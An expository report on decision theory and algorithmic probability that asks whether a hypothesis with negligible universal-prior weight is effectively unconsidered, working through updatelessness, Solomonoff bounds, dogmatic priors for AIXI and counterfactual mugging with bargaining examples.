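# Is a negligible prior weight the same as never having considered a hypothesis?

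## The question, and the ideas it rests on

A universal prior assigns a starting probability to every hypothesis a computer program can express, with lower probabilities for hypotheses that need longer programs. An agent that reasons from such a prior has, in one sense, thought of every computable hypothesis in advance. But some have so little probability that the agent may behave as though it had never thought of them. Whether this is the same as never having considered them is a question for decision theory, the study of rational choice, and for algorithmic probability, the branch of mathematics that derives probabilities from the lengths of programs.

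Suppose an agent must commit to a policy for dividing some good with an opponent before bargaining begins. The opponent may be of an ordinary type, which gives way when it foresees that the agent will stand firm. Or it may be of a second type, which follows an intricate code of fairness and lets the negotiation collapse if the agent's demand breaks the code, whatever the agent has committed to. Suppose also that the shortest description of the second type is longer than that of the ordinary type by 300 bits, or about 37 characters of text at eight bits a character. Under a universal prior, each extra bit halves the probability, so the second type is initially 2^-300 (about 5 × 10^-91) times as probable as the ordinary type. Should this agent choose any differently from an agent that had never thought of the code of fairness?

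Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) discuss a similar setting in *Open-minded updatelessness*. They worry that early AI systems might rush into bargaining commitments while their priors still lack important hypotheses, for example that an opponent has an attitude to fairness the system has not conceived of.

### Hypotheses, programs and weights

A hypothesis here is a computable rule that assigns probabilities to everything the agent might observe. Any observations will do if they can be encoded as a string of 0s and 1s. Sterkenburg's philosophical study *Universal Prediction* (2018) sets out the exact conditions. The rule, μ, assigns each finite string a number between 0 and 1. It assigns 1 to the empty string, and the numbers for the two possible continuations of any string x add up to the number for x: μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x). The hypothesis that the observations are tosses of a fair coin assigns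 2^-t to every string of length t. The hypothesis that the agent will only ever see 0s assigns 1 to every string of 0s and 0 to every other string. "Computable" means that some algorithm can approximate all these numbers to any desired accuracy. The prior excludes rules for which no such algorithm exists.

A program is a finite string of 0s and 1s that instructs a reference machine, the universal computer or programming language relative to which one measures length. The machine is universal because it can simulate any other machine, given that machine's code number and input. The description length of a hypothesis h, also called its Kolmogorov complexity and written K(h), is the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies h on the reference machine. K(h) measures the complexity of the rule, which may be far simpler than the data it produces. For example, the fair-coin hypothesis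 has a very short program, but a long run of tosses usually has no pattern and takes about as many bits to describe as there are tosses.

The universal prior turns these lengths into weights:

w(h) ≈ 2^-K(h)

The weight of a hypothesis is its probability before any evidence. The lecture slides *Universal Learning* give the same formula for the initial belief in each model. After each observation, their update rule multiplies the belief by the probability the model gave to that observation and then rescales, so evidence can raise a weight that began small. The proposal goes back to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work. Hutter (2007) argues in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that it completes the Bayesian framework, in which one starts from prior probabilities and revises them on evidence. Hutter points out that standard statistical guidelines for choosing the hypotheses and the prior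 are not always available and can fail in complex situations.

These weights can be probabilities only if they add up to no more than 1. If every binary string counted as a program, the total would be infinite, because there are 2^n strings of each length n, each with weight 2^-n, so the weights for each length would add up to 1. Solomonoff's successors therefore require programs to be prefix-free, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. For example, the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form a prefix-free set, and their weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 sum to 1.

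No prefix-free set can exceed that total. Suppose the machine's input is a series of fair coin tosses. The tosses begin with a given program of length L with probability 2^-L. They cannot begin with two different programs from the set, because one would then be the beginning of the other, which a prefix-free set rules out. These events are therefore mutually exclusive, so their probabilities sum to at most 1. Each hypothesis contributes only its shortest program, so the weights also sum to at most 1.

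The coin tosses also give a second way to define the prior. Lang, in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, defines a hypothesis's weight as the probability of drawing it by random sampling, instead of using its shortest program. Every program that specifies the hypothesis then adds to its weight, and the shortest adds the most. This is one reason to read the formula above as an approximation.

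Another reason is that K(h) depends on the reference machine. A programming language with a built-in command for the opponent's code of fairness can describe the second type of opponent in a few bits, while a description in a language without that command has to spell the code out. An interpreter lets one machine run another's programs, so if the interpreter takes c bits, K(h) is at most c bits larger on the first machine than on the second. The constant c is the same for all hypotheses, but for some pairs of machines it runs to thousands of bits. A change of machine can therefore shrink, close or reverse a gap of 300 bits, so the figure of 2^-300 holds only for one fixed machine.

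It also assumes that each type of opponent is a single hypothesis. A looser statement, such as "the opponent cares about fairness in some way", covers many hypotheses. Its probability is the sum of theirs, which can be large even if each one is tiny. Even a very long statement can be almost certain. For example, "any hypothesis except this one" takes about a million bits to state if the excluded hypothesis has a million-bit program with no shorter equivalent, but it has nearly all the probability.

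### Unawareness

Many chess beginners have never heard of *en passant*, the rule that lets a pawn capture an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares and landed beside it. Such a beginner has never considered the capture, so she hasn't assigned it any probability, even a tiny one, and has no plan for meeting it. Another player knows the rule and thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that her opponent will use it. The two may make the same moves all evening, but only the second could say at what odds she would bet on the capture or how she would reply to it.

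The beginner is in a state of unawareness, meaning that she has not conceived of the possibility. If she discovers the rule during a game, Macé and colleagues call the change "awareness growth". The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni uses "unawareness" more broadly, in a definition quoted in the essay *A case for ignoring unawareness*. The definition covers possible worlds that none of our hypotheses contain, and also worlds that we grasp only through a coarse description, such as "future people care about wild animals", which leaves out much that matters to their value. The beginner and the agent who has never thought of the code of fairness are both unaware in the first sense. A coarse description is a different problem, since the agent can at least give it a probability.

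Someone who has never considered a hypothesis cannot come to give it a low probability by ordinary updating. A comment in the online discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness* explains why with an example. Someone is aware of two propositions, X and Y, and is certain that at least one of them is true. Then she thinks of a rival, Z. Updating by Bayes' rule never lowers a probability of 1, so she must stay certain of "X or Y" and give Z a probability of 0. To take Z seriously, she has to construct a new prior. An agent with a universal prior doesn't have this problem with computable hypotheses, because even a prior weight of 2^-300 is greater than 0 and evidence can increase it.

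People can prepare for hypotheses they have not thought of by reserving some probability for a catch-all, "none of the hypotheses I have thought of is true". One of the essay's authors accepts, in the same discussion, that a catch-all could prevent some bad commitments. But a catch-all does not determine what to do once a specific new hypothesis has come to mind, and giving it a large weight does not help predict what that hypothesis will be.

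In this report, an agent is "de facto unaware" of a hypothesis if its prior includes the hypothesis but gives it so little weight that the agent acts as if it were absent.

### Policies, and two ways of judging them

A policy is a rule that says what to do after each possible observation: "take an umbrella if it is raining, otherwise leave it at home". Agents can differ in the probabilities they use to judge what the rule should prescribe. An updating agent waits for the observation, revises its probabilities and then picks the act that is best by the revised probabilities. An updateless agent follows the policy that has the highest expected utility under its prior, whatever it has since observed. Macé and colleagues write the quantity that the updateless agent maximises as

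U(σ) = Σ p(σ → o) u(o)

where σ is a policy, the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, u(o) is the utility of an outcome, and p(σ → o) is the prior probability that the outcome results if the agent follows the policy.

The two agents behave alike in the umbrella case, but they act differently in counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment that Soto (2024) uses to introduce updatelessness in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $1,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450, and refusing has an expected value of $0. An updating agent that has seen the coin land heads gives the tails world a probability of 0, so it sees paying only as a loss of $100 and refuses. An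 updateless agent still gives the tails world a probability of one half, so it pays.

An updateless agent can still learn. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the originators of this family of decision theories, argues in a comment on Soto's essay that such an agent learns by responding to new information in the way its earlier self would have wanted, and Soto agrees. The agent can look out of the window and take an umbrella if it is raining, because its policy can depend on observations in as much detail as one likes. But the weights it uses to judge the policy stay fixed.

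### The argument

The case for treating a negligible weight as unawareness has three premises.

1. A hypothesis with a long description has negligible weight.
2. A negligible weight changes no decision.
3. A hypothesis that changes no decision might as well be absent.

If all three premises are true, an agent with a universal prior is de facto unaware of every hypothesis with a long enough description, even though its prior includes all of them. The argument is a reconstruction from published parts. Premise 1 rests on the formula for the universal prior, and a calculation by Macé and colleagues illustrates how premise 2 can hold.

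The example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each prefers that the other swerve. Alice's opponent is a predictor that moves first. A normal predictor foresees her policy and swerves if she is going to dare no matter what. A "crazy" predictor always dares. If Alice commits to daring, she gets 0 against the normal predictor, but crashes against the crazy one and gets −10. Her expected utility is therefore −10p, where p is the probability that the predictor is crazy. If she commits to swerving whenever the predictor dares, both types will dare and she gets −1 either way. Swerving is the better policy only if p is greater than 1/10.

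If the crazy predictor has the same weight as the 300-bit opponent, daring has an expected utility of about −5 × 10^-90, compared with −1 for swerving. For an Alice who had never conceived of a crazy predictor, the figures would be 0 and −1. Both Alices commit to daring, and the weight would have to be some 10^89 times larger for their commitments to differ.

Premise 1 concerns only the length of a hypothesis's description, and it follows from the formula once someone has fixed the reference machine and said how small "negligible" is. It is consistent with Demski's (2024) remark, in *In defense of open-minded UDT*, that a broad prior of Solomonoff's kind "gives lots of crazy worlds non-negligible probability", because a strange world can have a short description, such as "A powerful being punishes everyone who pays the mugger". Premise 1 therefore doesn't justify dismissing a hypothesis for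 being bizarre.

Premise 3 is harmless if "no decision" means none at all, including any the agent might face after further evidence, but doubtful if it means only the decision at hand. A chess player who knows about *en passant* and one who does not may play identically until they see such a capture. The first will then adjust a probability, while the second will have to rebuild her model of the game. An updateless agent that rebuilds its model this way also faces the question of whether to reconsider policies it has already adopted, which is the subject of open-minded updatelessness.

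Most of the dispute is about premise 2. A decision depends on the stakes as well as the weights. Suppose one policy is better by an amount m if the opponent is ordinary, and another is better by an amount s if the opponent is of the second type. The agent should choose the second policy when 2^-300 × s is greater than m, that is, when s is more than about 2 × 10^90 times m. In Alice's game m is 1 and s is 9, so the ratio is far too small. But the definition of the prior doesn't limit the ratio of s to m. If the two policies do equally well against the ordinary opponent, m is 0, and any positive weight on the second type is enough to favor the second policy, provided the agent has the computing time to reach that hypothesis.

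## How small the weights are, and how much evidence overcomes them

Premise 1, that a hypothesis with a long description has negligible weight, relies on a formula that counts only the shortest program. Every hypothesis also has infinitely many longer programs, and if it had enough of them, their combined weight might be far greater than 2^-K(h).

### Counting every program

Adding comments that the machine ignores turns one program into many that do the same thing, but apart from a fixed overhead, this can at most double the weight. Programs must be prefix-free, so the machine has to be able to tell where a comment ends. A program of L bits with a comment of k bits must therefore also encode k, which takes K(k) bits. There are 2^k possible comments of that length, and each makes the program 2^k times less probable, so together the padded programs add 2^-L × 2^-K(k). Over all k, these additions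 sum to at most 2^-L. If the programs didn't have to encode k, each comment length would add 2^-L and the total would grow without limit.

For finite strings, the coding theorem extends this to every way of producing many programs for the same string. Let m(x) be the probability that the reference machine prints the string x when coin tosses supply its program. This is the sum of 2^-length over all programs for x. By the theorem, K(x), the length of the shortest program for x, equals -log2 m(x), up to a constant that is the same for all strings. As *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) explains, an object with many long descriptions must also have a short one. Suppose that 2^100 different programs, each 400 bits long, print x. Together they contribute 2^-300 to m(x), so x also has a program of about 300 bits.

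The proof constructs that program. A computer runs all programs in parallel and, for each string, keeps a tally of the weights of the programs that have printed it. Whenever the tally for x passes a new power of two, say 2^-j, the computer reserves for x an unused code word of about j bits. It never runs out of code words, because the tallies for all strings add up to at most 1. To decode a word, the decoder repeats this procedure until the word is reserved, then outputs the string it was reserved for. In the lecture notes' version, the shortest code word for x is at most four bits longer than -log2 m(x), and running the decoder on the universal machine adds a fixed number of bits.

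Hypotheses are harder to tally than strings. A computer can check that a program has printed a given string, but a hypothesis assigns probabilities to infinitely many strings, and no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs compute the same rule. In *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, Lang concludes that the coding theorem probably fails for hypotheses, unless someone finds an entirely different proof. If it does, some hypotheses have more weight than we would estimate from their shortest program.

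Weights that count every program also depend more heavily on the machine. Changing the machine alters 2^-K(h) by at most a fixed factor, but Lang reports an argument by Cole Wyeth, who gave feedback on a draft, that the program-counting weights have no such guarantee. For example, a machine could accept a hypothesis only if its code appears twice in a row. It would still be universal, but the doubling would square the weight of every code, so a hypothesis with a total weight of 2^-300 would drop to 2^-600 or less. Wyeth suggests that a computable list containing each hypothesis exactly once might fix this by leaving no duplicates to count, but calls the existence of such a list an "unverified guess".

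For the agent in the bargaining example, a hypothesis whose shortest program is 300 bits long would need at least 2^280 programs to reach a weight of one in a million. Lang mentions that a theory can have very many programs if it comes out the same in any of a huge number of coordinate systems. But a short program can usually pick a simple default system, and that program then has much of the combined weight by itself.

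Extra programs can also change predictions only to a limited extent, because predictions depend only on the probabilities of finite strings of observations. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* cites a result by Gács that, for machines that write their output bit by bit, the exact coding theorem fails slightly for the beginnings of outputs. If the probability that the output begins with x is 2^-n, then some program of about n + K(n) bits produces an output that begins with x. Specifying the number 300 takes about 15 bits, so for a string with probability 2^-300 the correction is about 15 bits plus a constant. Counting the extra programs therefore weakens Premise 1 only a little.

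### Weights that are tiny singly but not together

Some hypotheses have the form "the first million observations are exactly the bits in this table, and the rest are 0s". There are 2^1,000,000 such tables. Very few have a pattern that would shorten their description, since at most a fraction of about 2^-k of strings can be compressed by k bits. A typical table therefore has a weight near 2^-1,000,000.

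All tables of n bits together have far more weight than a typical one has alone. A program for a table of n bits can consist of a program for the number n, which takes K(n) bits, followed by the table itself. The total weight of all 2^n tables is then at least about 2^n × 2^-(n + K(n)) = 2^-K(n), and *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* proves that it is at most a constant times this. One million is a simple number, and on a machine that can specify it in 20 bits, all million-bit tables together have a weight of about one in a million.

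Grouping objects by description length gives the same result. About 2^(n - K(n)) objects have a shortest description of roughly n bits, and each has a weight of about 2^-n, so their combined weight is about 2^-K(n). The total weight of everything that takes at least L bits to describe is therefore close to the sum of 2^-K(n) over all n ≥ L, which is the prior's total weight on whole numbers of at least L.

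As L grows, this total shrinks more slowly than any computable function that falls steadily towards 0, even one as slow as 1/log log log L. To prove it, let f be such a function, and let N(j) be the first whole number at which f is below 2^-j. A program can find N(j) from j, so K(N(j)) is at most a constant more than K(j), which is at most about 2 log2 j. N(j) therefore has a weight of at least c/j², where c is a positive constant. For any L from N(j) up to N(j+1), f(L) is below 2^-j. The numbers of size L or more include N(j+1), so their total weight is at least c/(j+1)². This is greater than 2^-j once j is large enough, and from then on the total weight is always greater than f.

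Andreev (2017), in *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity*, studies how far along the whole numbers one must go before the rest weigh less than 2^-n in total. This distance grows faster than any computable function of n. Andreev also shows that when the remaining numbers have a large total weight, much of that weight comes from a few huge but simple numbers, such as 10 to the power of 10^100. If the remaining numbers weigh 2^-n in total, at least one of them weighs nearly that much alone, within a factor that grows only slightly faster than n.

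An agent that ignored every hypothesis longer than 300 bits might be ignoring a total weight of one in a million or more, even though none of those hypotheses individually weighed more than 2^-300. This total doesn't make the fairness code, or any other particular long hypothesis, less negligible. Among the million-bit tables that still fit the observations, about half have a 0 in the next place and half have a 1, and this remains true after every observation. Together, the tables therefore give the same predictions as the short hypothesis that a fair coin decides the first million observations.

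Moving weight from a mixture to its members doesn't change what the agent expects. Lang gives a small example in an exchange about his introduction. If a hypothesis ν is an equal mixture of ν0 and ν1, a prior with one third on each of the three gives the same predictions as a prior with one half on each of ν0 and ν1. If the coin hypothesis has a weight of 2^-20 and that weight is divided equally among the 2^1,000,000 tables, each table gets 2^-1,000,020, which is about what it already had.

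The joint weight of a class of hypotheses affects a decision only to the extent that they favor the same policy. Suppose each table encodes a different code of fairness, as a list of the demands that the opponent will punish. Any given demand is on about half of the lists, so the class gives the agent no reason to prefer one demand to another. If all the codes instead list every demand for more than half of the good, the agent has a reason to ask for no more than half. But a short hypothesis, that the opponent punishes demands above one half and is otherwise unpredictable, already gives the agent that reason.

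### The price of a long description, in evidence

A particular long hypothesis can gain influence if the evidence favors it. Let h be the hypothesis that the opponent follows the intricate code of fairness, and let g be the hypothesis that it is of the ordinary type. The description of h is longer by d = K(h) - K(g) bits, so the prior odds of h against g are 2^-d. Updating on observations x multiplies these odds by the ratio of the probabilities that h and g gave to x, because the rescaling factor is the same for both and cancels:

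posterior odds = 2^-d × h(x)/g(x)

In the running example d is 300. Suppose the agent can watch the opponent deal with other people, and that h, the code of fairness, predicts each of the opponent's replies with certainty while g gives each reply a probability of one half. Each reply that fits h then doubles the odds in its favor. After 280 replies the odds are still about a million to one against h, so the agent has had good reason to ignore it. After 300 they are even, and after 320 they are about a million to one in favor of h.

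The number of observations needed to overcome a small prior weight depends on how sharply the two hypotheses disagree. One can measure the disagreement as the average number of bits of evidence for h, log2(h(x)/g(x)), that an observation x provides if h is true.

| Probability under h | Probability of the same reply under g | Bits per observation | Observations for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 2 | 150 |
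| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 300 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.53 | about 565 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.0145 | about 20,700 |

A single observation is enough if it is improbable enough under g. If h predicts a 300-bit message exactly and g makes every message of that length equally likely, receiving the predicted message makes the odds even.

The formula compares only two hypotheses, and a third may fit the same replies. Suppose a simple code, "refuse any demand above one half", needs 40 bits more than g and agrees with the intricate code in all but very unusual cases. The evidence then favors both codes over g, but the intricate code still has only 2^-260 times the weight of the simple one. It starts to gain on the simple code only when an unusual case occurs.

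### A bound on the total error

In 1978 Solomonoff proved a general guarantee, for any computable source of data. Let μ be the true hypothesis, let μ_t be the probability it gives to a 1 at step t after the observations so far, and let M_t be the probability that the agent gets by averaging over its whole universal prior. For binary observations,

Σ E[(M_t - μ_t)²] ≤ ½ ln 2 × K(μ) ≈ 0.35 × K(μ)

up to a constant. The sum runs over all steps, without end, and E is the average over data that μ generates. With a true hypothesis of 300 bits, the total is at most about 104. The agent's probability can then be wrong by more than 0.1 on at most 10,400 occasions on average, since each contributes more than 0.01 to the sum.

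The constant is ½ ln 2 in Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* and ln 2 in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011). The two results agree, because the larger constant covers the squared errors for both symbols, 0 and 1, at each step. The probabilities of the two symbols add up to 1, so an error in one is matched by an equal error in the other, and the sum doubles.

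The constant comes from a short derivation. The agent's probability for any string x is an average that includes μ with weight 2^-K(μ), so it is at least 2^-K(μ) × μ(x). The natural logarithm of the ratio of μ(x) to the agent's probability is therefore at most K(μ) × ln 2, however long x is. On average, this logarithm equals the sum of the relative entropies at each step, which measure how far one probability distribution is from another. For two symbols, the relative entropy at a step is at least 2(M_t - μ_t)², so the expected sum of the squared differences is at most K(μ) × ln 2 / 2.

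If the true hypothesis is deterministic, its prior weight limits how many wrong guesses an agent can make when it always guesses the symbol it finds more probable. When the agent guesses wrong, it has given the actual symbol a probability of at most one half, so the probability it assigns to the sequence so far falls by at least half. That probability can never fall below the weight of the true hypothesis. If the weight is 2^-300, the agent makes at most 300 wrong guesses in total.

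This also limits the harm from an awkward reference machine. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that on a "gruesome" machine, ten 0s followed by endless 1s can be simpler than endless 0s. Two universal priors may therefore disagree about what follows a run of 0s, though they converge as data accumulate. If an interpreter between the machines takes c bits, switching machines raises the limit on wrong guesses by at most c. Neth's objection is that computable approximations to these priors do not always converge, which matters to an agent whose search takes time and computation.

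### Evidence that comes too late

Solomonoff's bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. If the fairness code and the ordinary type predict the same behavior for the first thousand rounds, the odds stay at 2^-300 during those rounds. An agent that stops after round 1,000 therefore never has a reason to change its mind.

Even when each observation is informative, an agent may get too few to overcome a small prior. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than the agent's lifetime of m steps, nothing guarantees that the agent will make fewer than m errors. An agent that gets 200 of the one-bit replies from the running example finishes with odds of 2^-100, or about 8 × 10^-31, for the true hypothesis. At ordinary stakes, it will have acted throughout as if the hypothesis were absent.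 An agent that must commit before observing its opponent has even lower odds, 2^-300.

Leike and Hutter also construct an extreme case for an agent with a fixed lifetime and two possible actions at each step. Their reference machine treats the first m bits of every program as a key. If bit k of the key is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action at step k for the other one before sending it to the environment. Every key is equally probable, so the environment is equally likely to receive either action, whatever the agent does. All policies therefore have the same expected reward, and no observation within the agent's lifetime changes this. The construction requires a machine with no programs of m bits or fewer, which Leike and Hutter call unnatural.

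### Tests that the agent never makes

Some evidence appears only if the agent acts to get it, and Leike and Hutter show how a prior can keep the agent from doing so. They study AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which chooses actions to maximize expected future reward under a universal prior over environments. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and AIXI averages future rewards with more weight on earlier ones.

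Leike and Hutter construct what they call the dogmatic prior from any computable policy π, however poor, a small number ε, and an ordinary universal mixture of environments, ξ. They define a new environment, ν, that copies ξ for as long as the agent follows π and gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure. The dogmatic prior mixes the two, with weight ½ on ν and ε/2 on ξ. It still gives every computable environment a positive weight, so it qualifies as a universal prior.

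While the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it observes, so the likelihood ratio is always 1 and the odds stay at 1 to ε. Departing from π earns nothing if ν is true and at most 1 if ξ is true, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. As long as the expected value of π is more than ε, the agent sticks to it. With ε = 0.01, the agent will keep following a policy that earns 0.02 even if another would earn 1.

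In this case the agent gives ξ, under which departures may be harmless, a probability of about 1 in 100, which is not especially small. Leike and Hutter give the program length needed to run the original machine on the dogmatic one as -log2 ε bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. Seven bits are enough to keep the agent from ever making the test, whereas in the running example 320 unsolicited replies overcame 300 bits. A bargainer who is 99% sure that a single soft offer would ruin all its later negotiations may never make one, and so never find out how its opponents would respond.

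In their prediction example, the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets every third bit right. An agent with the matching dogmatic prior earns an average of one third, while random guessing would earn one half. If the agent cares only about its next reward, the threat of endless punishment does not deter it, and it predicts well. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the construction to classes of environments that do not contain the mixture ξ. It gives each environment a twin that behaves identically under π but punishes every departure from π, and makes the twin much more probable than the original.

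None of this contradicts Solomonoff's bound. AIXI learns to predict the results of the policy it follows, but it may not learn what other actions would have led to. The usual remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were true. This can work when the neglected possibilities have a probability of 1 in 100. It doesn't help with a single hypothesis at 2^-300, because the agent would practically never draw it. Leike and Hutter warn that an agent that explores more aggressively must take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

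### Agents that keep only the best hypothesis

The guarantees so far are for an agent that averages over all its hypotheses. Many practical methods instead select the hypothesis with the highest product of weight and fit to the data, and predict from that alone. Poland and Hutter (2005) compare the two approaches in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*. MDL stands for minimum description length, since the selected hypothesis gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data.

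If the true hypothesis has weight w, the averaging agent's total expected squared error, summed over both symbols, is at most ln(1/w). For agents that select a hypothesis, Poland and Hutter prove bounds ranging from 2/w to 32/w, depending on the variant. With w = 2^-300, the averaging agent's bound is about 208, and the lowest bound for selecting agents is about 4 × 10^90.

The gap can be real. In one example, there are 1,024 hypotheses of equal weight. The true one predicts 1s forever, and each of the others predicts 1s up to a different point and 0s from then on. In one variant of the method, the agent finds the best hypothesis for each possible next symbol and compares the two. For 1,023 steps in a row, exactly one surviving hypothesis predicts a 0, and it has the same weight as the best hypothesis that predicts a 1. The agent therefore gives each symbol a probability of one half at each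 of these steps, and its total squared error is about 511. An averaging agent takes into account that nearly all the surviving hypotheses predict a 1, so its total error is less than 1.3.

Poland and Hutter also describe a milder case, in which the data are tosses of a fair coin and the rival hypotheses are coins with slightly different biases. The total error can again be on the order of 1/w, but the error at each step soon becomes small. They consider this tolerable in practice.

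For the agent facing the fairness code, averaging over hypotheses differs from using only the best one mainly before the odds are even. After 299 of the replies that h predicts with certainty, the odds of h against g are 1 to 2. An agent that averages over these two hypotheses gives h a probability of one third, and may already be making cautious demands. An agent that predicts only from the best hypothesis still uses g, and is de facto unaware of h until the odds favor h. It can switch then only because it rechecks the full list of hypotheses after each observation. If it had deleted h at the start to save space, no number of replies would restore it.

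### What the updating agent has

An agent that has never conceived of the code of fairness cannot update towards it, and may not even notice from the evidence that it is missing a hypothesis. An agent with only the ordinary hypothesis gives a probability of 2^-320 to a sequence of 320 replies that follows the code exactly. It gives the same probability to every other sequence of 320 replies, so this one looks no stranger than the rest. The sequence is remarkable because it matches the code's predictions, and the agent has no such predictions to compare it with.

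An updating agent with a universal prior has those predictions from the start, along with a definite rule for how much evidence offsets a longer description. Before the evidence arrives, it may choose exactly as the unaware agent does, but it is disposed to choose differently afterward. This disposition is useful only if informative observations come before the decision and the agent is willing to run any tests they require. An agent that ranks its policies by the prior alone does not get this benefit in the same form.

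## What a tiny weight does when the policy is judged in advance

An updateless agent's weights stay fixed, but its policy can still depend on what it observes. According to McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs before it receives any input, and picks the best one. When an input arrives, the agent looks up the output in that mapping. In the bargaining example, the mapping might include "if the opponent's 320 replies all fit the code of fairness, ask for half" and "if they do not, ask for 90 percent".

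A weight of 2^-300 can be enough to determine whether the best mapping contains such an entry, provided the entry affects payoffs only in worlds where those replies occur. If the entry also affects payoffs under a much more probable hypothesis, that weight is usually too small to change the result.

### Decisions that split up by observation

In a separable decision, an act taken after an observation o affects payoffs only in worlds where o occurs. Let P(o|h) be the probability of o under hypothesis h, and let U(h, o, a) be the utility of act a after o if h is true. The expected utility of a policy π under the prior is then

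EU(π) = Σ_o Σ_h w(h) P(o|h) U(h, o, π(o))

The act that π prescribes after o appears only in the terms for o. The agent can therefore build the best policy one observation at a time, choosing for each o the act a that maximizes

Σ_h w(h) P(o|h) U(h, o, a)

An updating agent that has seen o maximizes this sum divided by the total probability of o. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change which act scores highest, so in separable decisions the two agents choose the same act.

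Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the essay that introduced the updateless approach, illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Someone draws the balls one by one, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball is red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the color that comes up. The agent treats all orders of drawing as equally probable throughout, and looks for the mapping from past draws to predictions with the best average score. That mapping always predicts the share of red among the remaining balls: 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red, and 3/8 after two reds. An updating agent would get the same numbers from Bayes' rule.

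Dai's agent leaves a world out of the calculation if the agent never receives the input in question in that world and nothing there depends on how the agent would respond to that input. It never sets the world's probability to 0 and rescales the rest. In a separable decision, every world that meets the first condition also meets the second.

Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change which act has the highest sum, so only their ratios matter. Suppose o can occur only under h, h has a weight of 2^-300, and under h one act is worth a cent more than another. The better act comes out ahead by 2^-300 cents, and no other term in the sum can offset this. Premise 2, that a negligible weight changes no decision, is therefore false here. Raising the weight of h to 1/2 would not change which act is better, but lowering it to 0 would leave the two acts tied.

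If h has a weight of 0 and no other hypothesis allows o, every act after o scores 0, so the prior gives no guidance. An updating agent would have to divide 0 by 0. If another hypothesis does allow o, an agent without h acts on that hypothesis alone, as an agent whose prior left out the code of fairness would after the 320 fitting replies.

### Acts that pay off in other worlds

In a linked decision, an act taken after o also affects payoffs in worlds where o never occurs. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009) introduced the standard example. A predictor called Omega flips a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid on tails. The policy of paying therefore has an expected value of $4,950.

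Nesov removes the ordinary reasons for paying. The agent learns of the deal only after the toss, so it can't have signed a contract beforehand. It will never meet Omega again, and the payment has no other effect on its world. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* says that agents following causal or evidential decision theory refuse a one-time request, while agents following updateless decision theory pay.

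In the heads world, the agent is never asked for $100, but what happens there depends on how it would answer. The heads world therefore fails Dai's second condition, and the agent has to keep it in the calculation. *UDT1.01*, the opening post of a series on formalizing updateless decision theory, calls such influence "acausal" or "cross-branch". In its formal model, the probability of the next observation can depend on the agent's whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. The agent learns from an observation where it is in the tree of possible histories, and so which entry of its policy to carry out, but it still counts the other branches when it evaluates the policy.

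Take two policies that differ only after o. One performs a costly act and the other refuses. The act causes a loss under h, where o can occur. Under another hypothesis, h', o never occurs, but a predictor gives the agent some gain if it would have performed the act after o. The policy of performing the act is better by

w(h') × gain − w(h) × P(o|h) × loss

If h makes o certain and the weights follow the universal prior, the agent performs the act when

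gain × 2^-K(h') > loss × 2^-K(h)

Suppose h takes 300 more bits to describe than h'. The agent then accepts any loss under h of up to 2^300 times the gain under h'. To gain one cent under h', it would give up as much as 2 × 10^88 dollars under h. It would do so even after seeing o, when its evidence has ruled out h' and shows that it is in h.

The rule explains why evidence can make up for a long hypothesis's low prior in a separable decision but not in a linked one. A likelihood can't exceed 1, so no observation raises the term for h above 2^-K(h). In a separable decision, evidence helps h by shrinking its rivals' terms, as the 320 replies shrink the ordinary type's term to 2^-320. In a linked decision, the term for h' doesn't shrink, because it doesn't contain the probability of o. The only likelihood in the comparison is P(o|h). If that is one in a thousand, the agent accepts a loss a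 thousand times larger than if it were 1, because it will bear the loss so rarely.

*In defense of open-minded UDT* repeats the mugging to test how far to take this. Omega comes back every week, citing the same coin toss, and asks for another $100. Had the coin landed the other way, Omega would have paid $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have paid. After 100 weeks the agent has handed over $10,000, and by its own reckoning the case for paying again is exactly as good as it was the first time. Demski suspects that many readers will feel foolish by then.

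In an online discussion, Demski also works through an example in which a single change turns a separable decision into a linked one. An agent gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that only puppies have value and that only rainbows do, and it will learn which is true before it acts. Making puppies is worth 90 if puppies have value, and making rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows do. In the separable version, only what the agent makes in the actual world counts. In the linked version, what it would have made in the other world counts just as much. The expected values are:

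| Policy | Only the actual world counts | Both worlds count |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what turns out to have value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what turns out to have no value | 0 | 95 |

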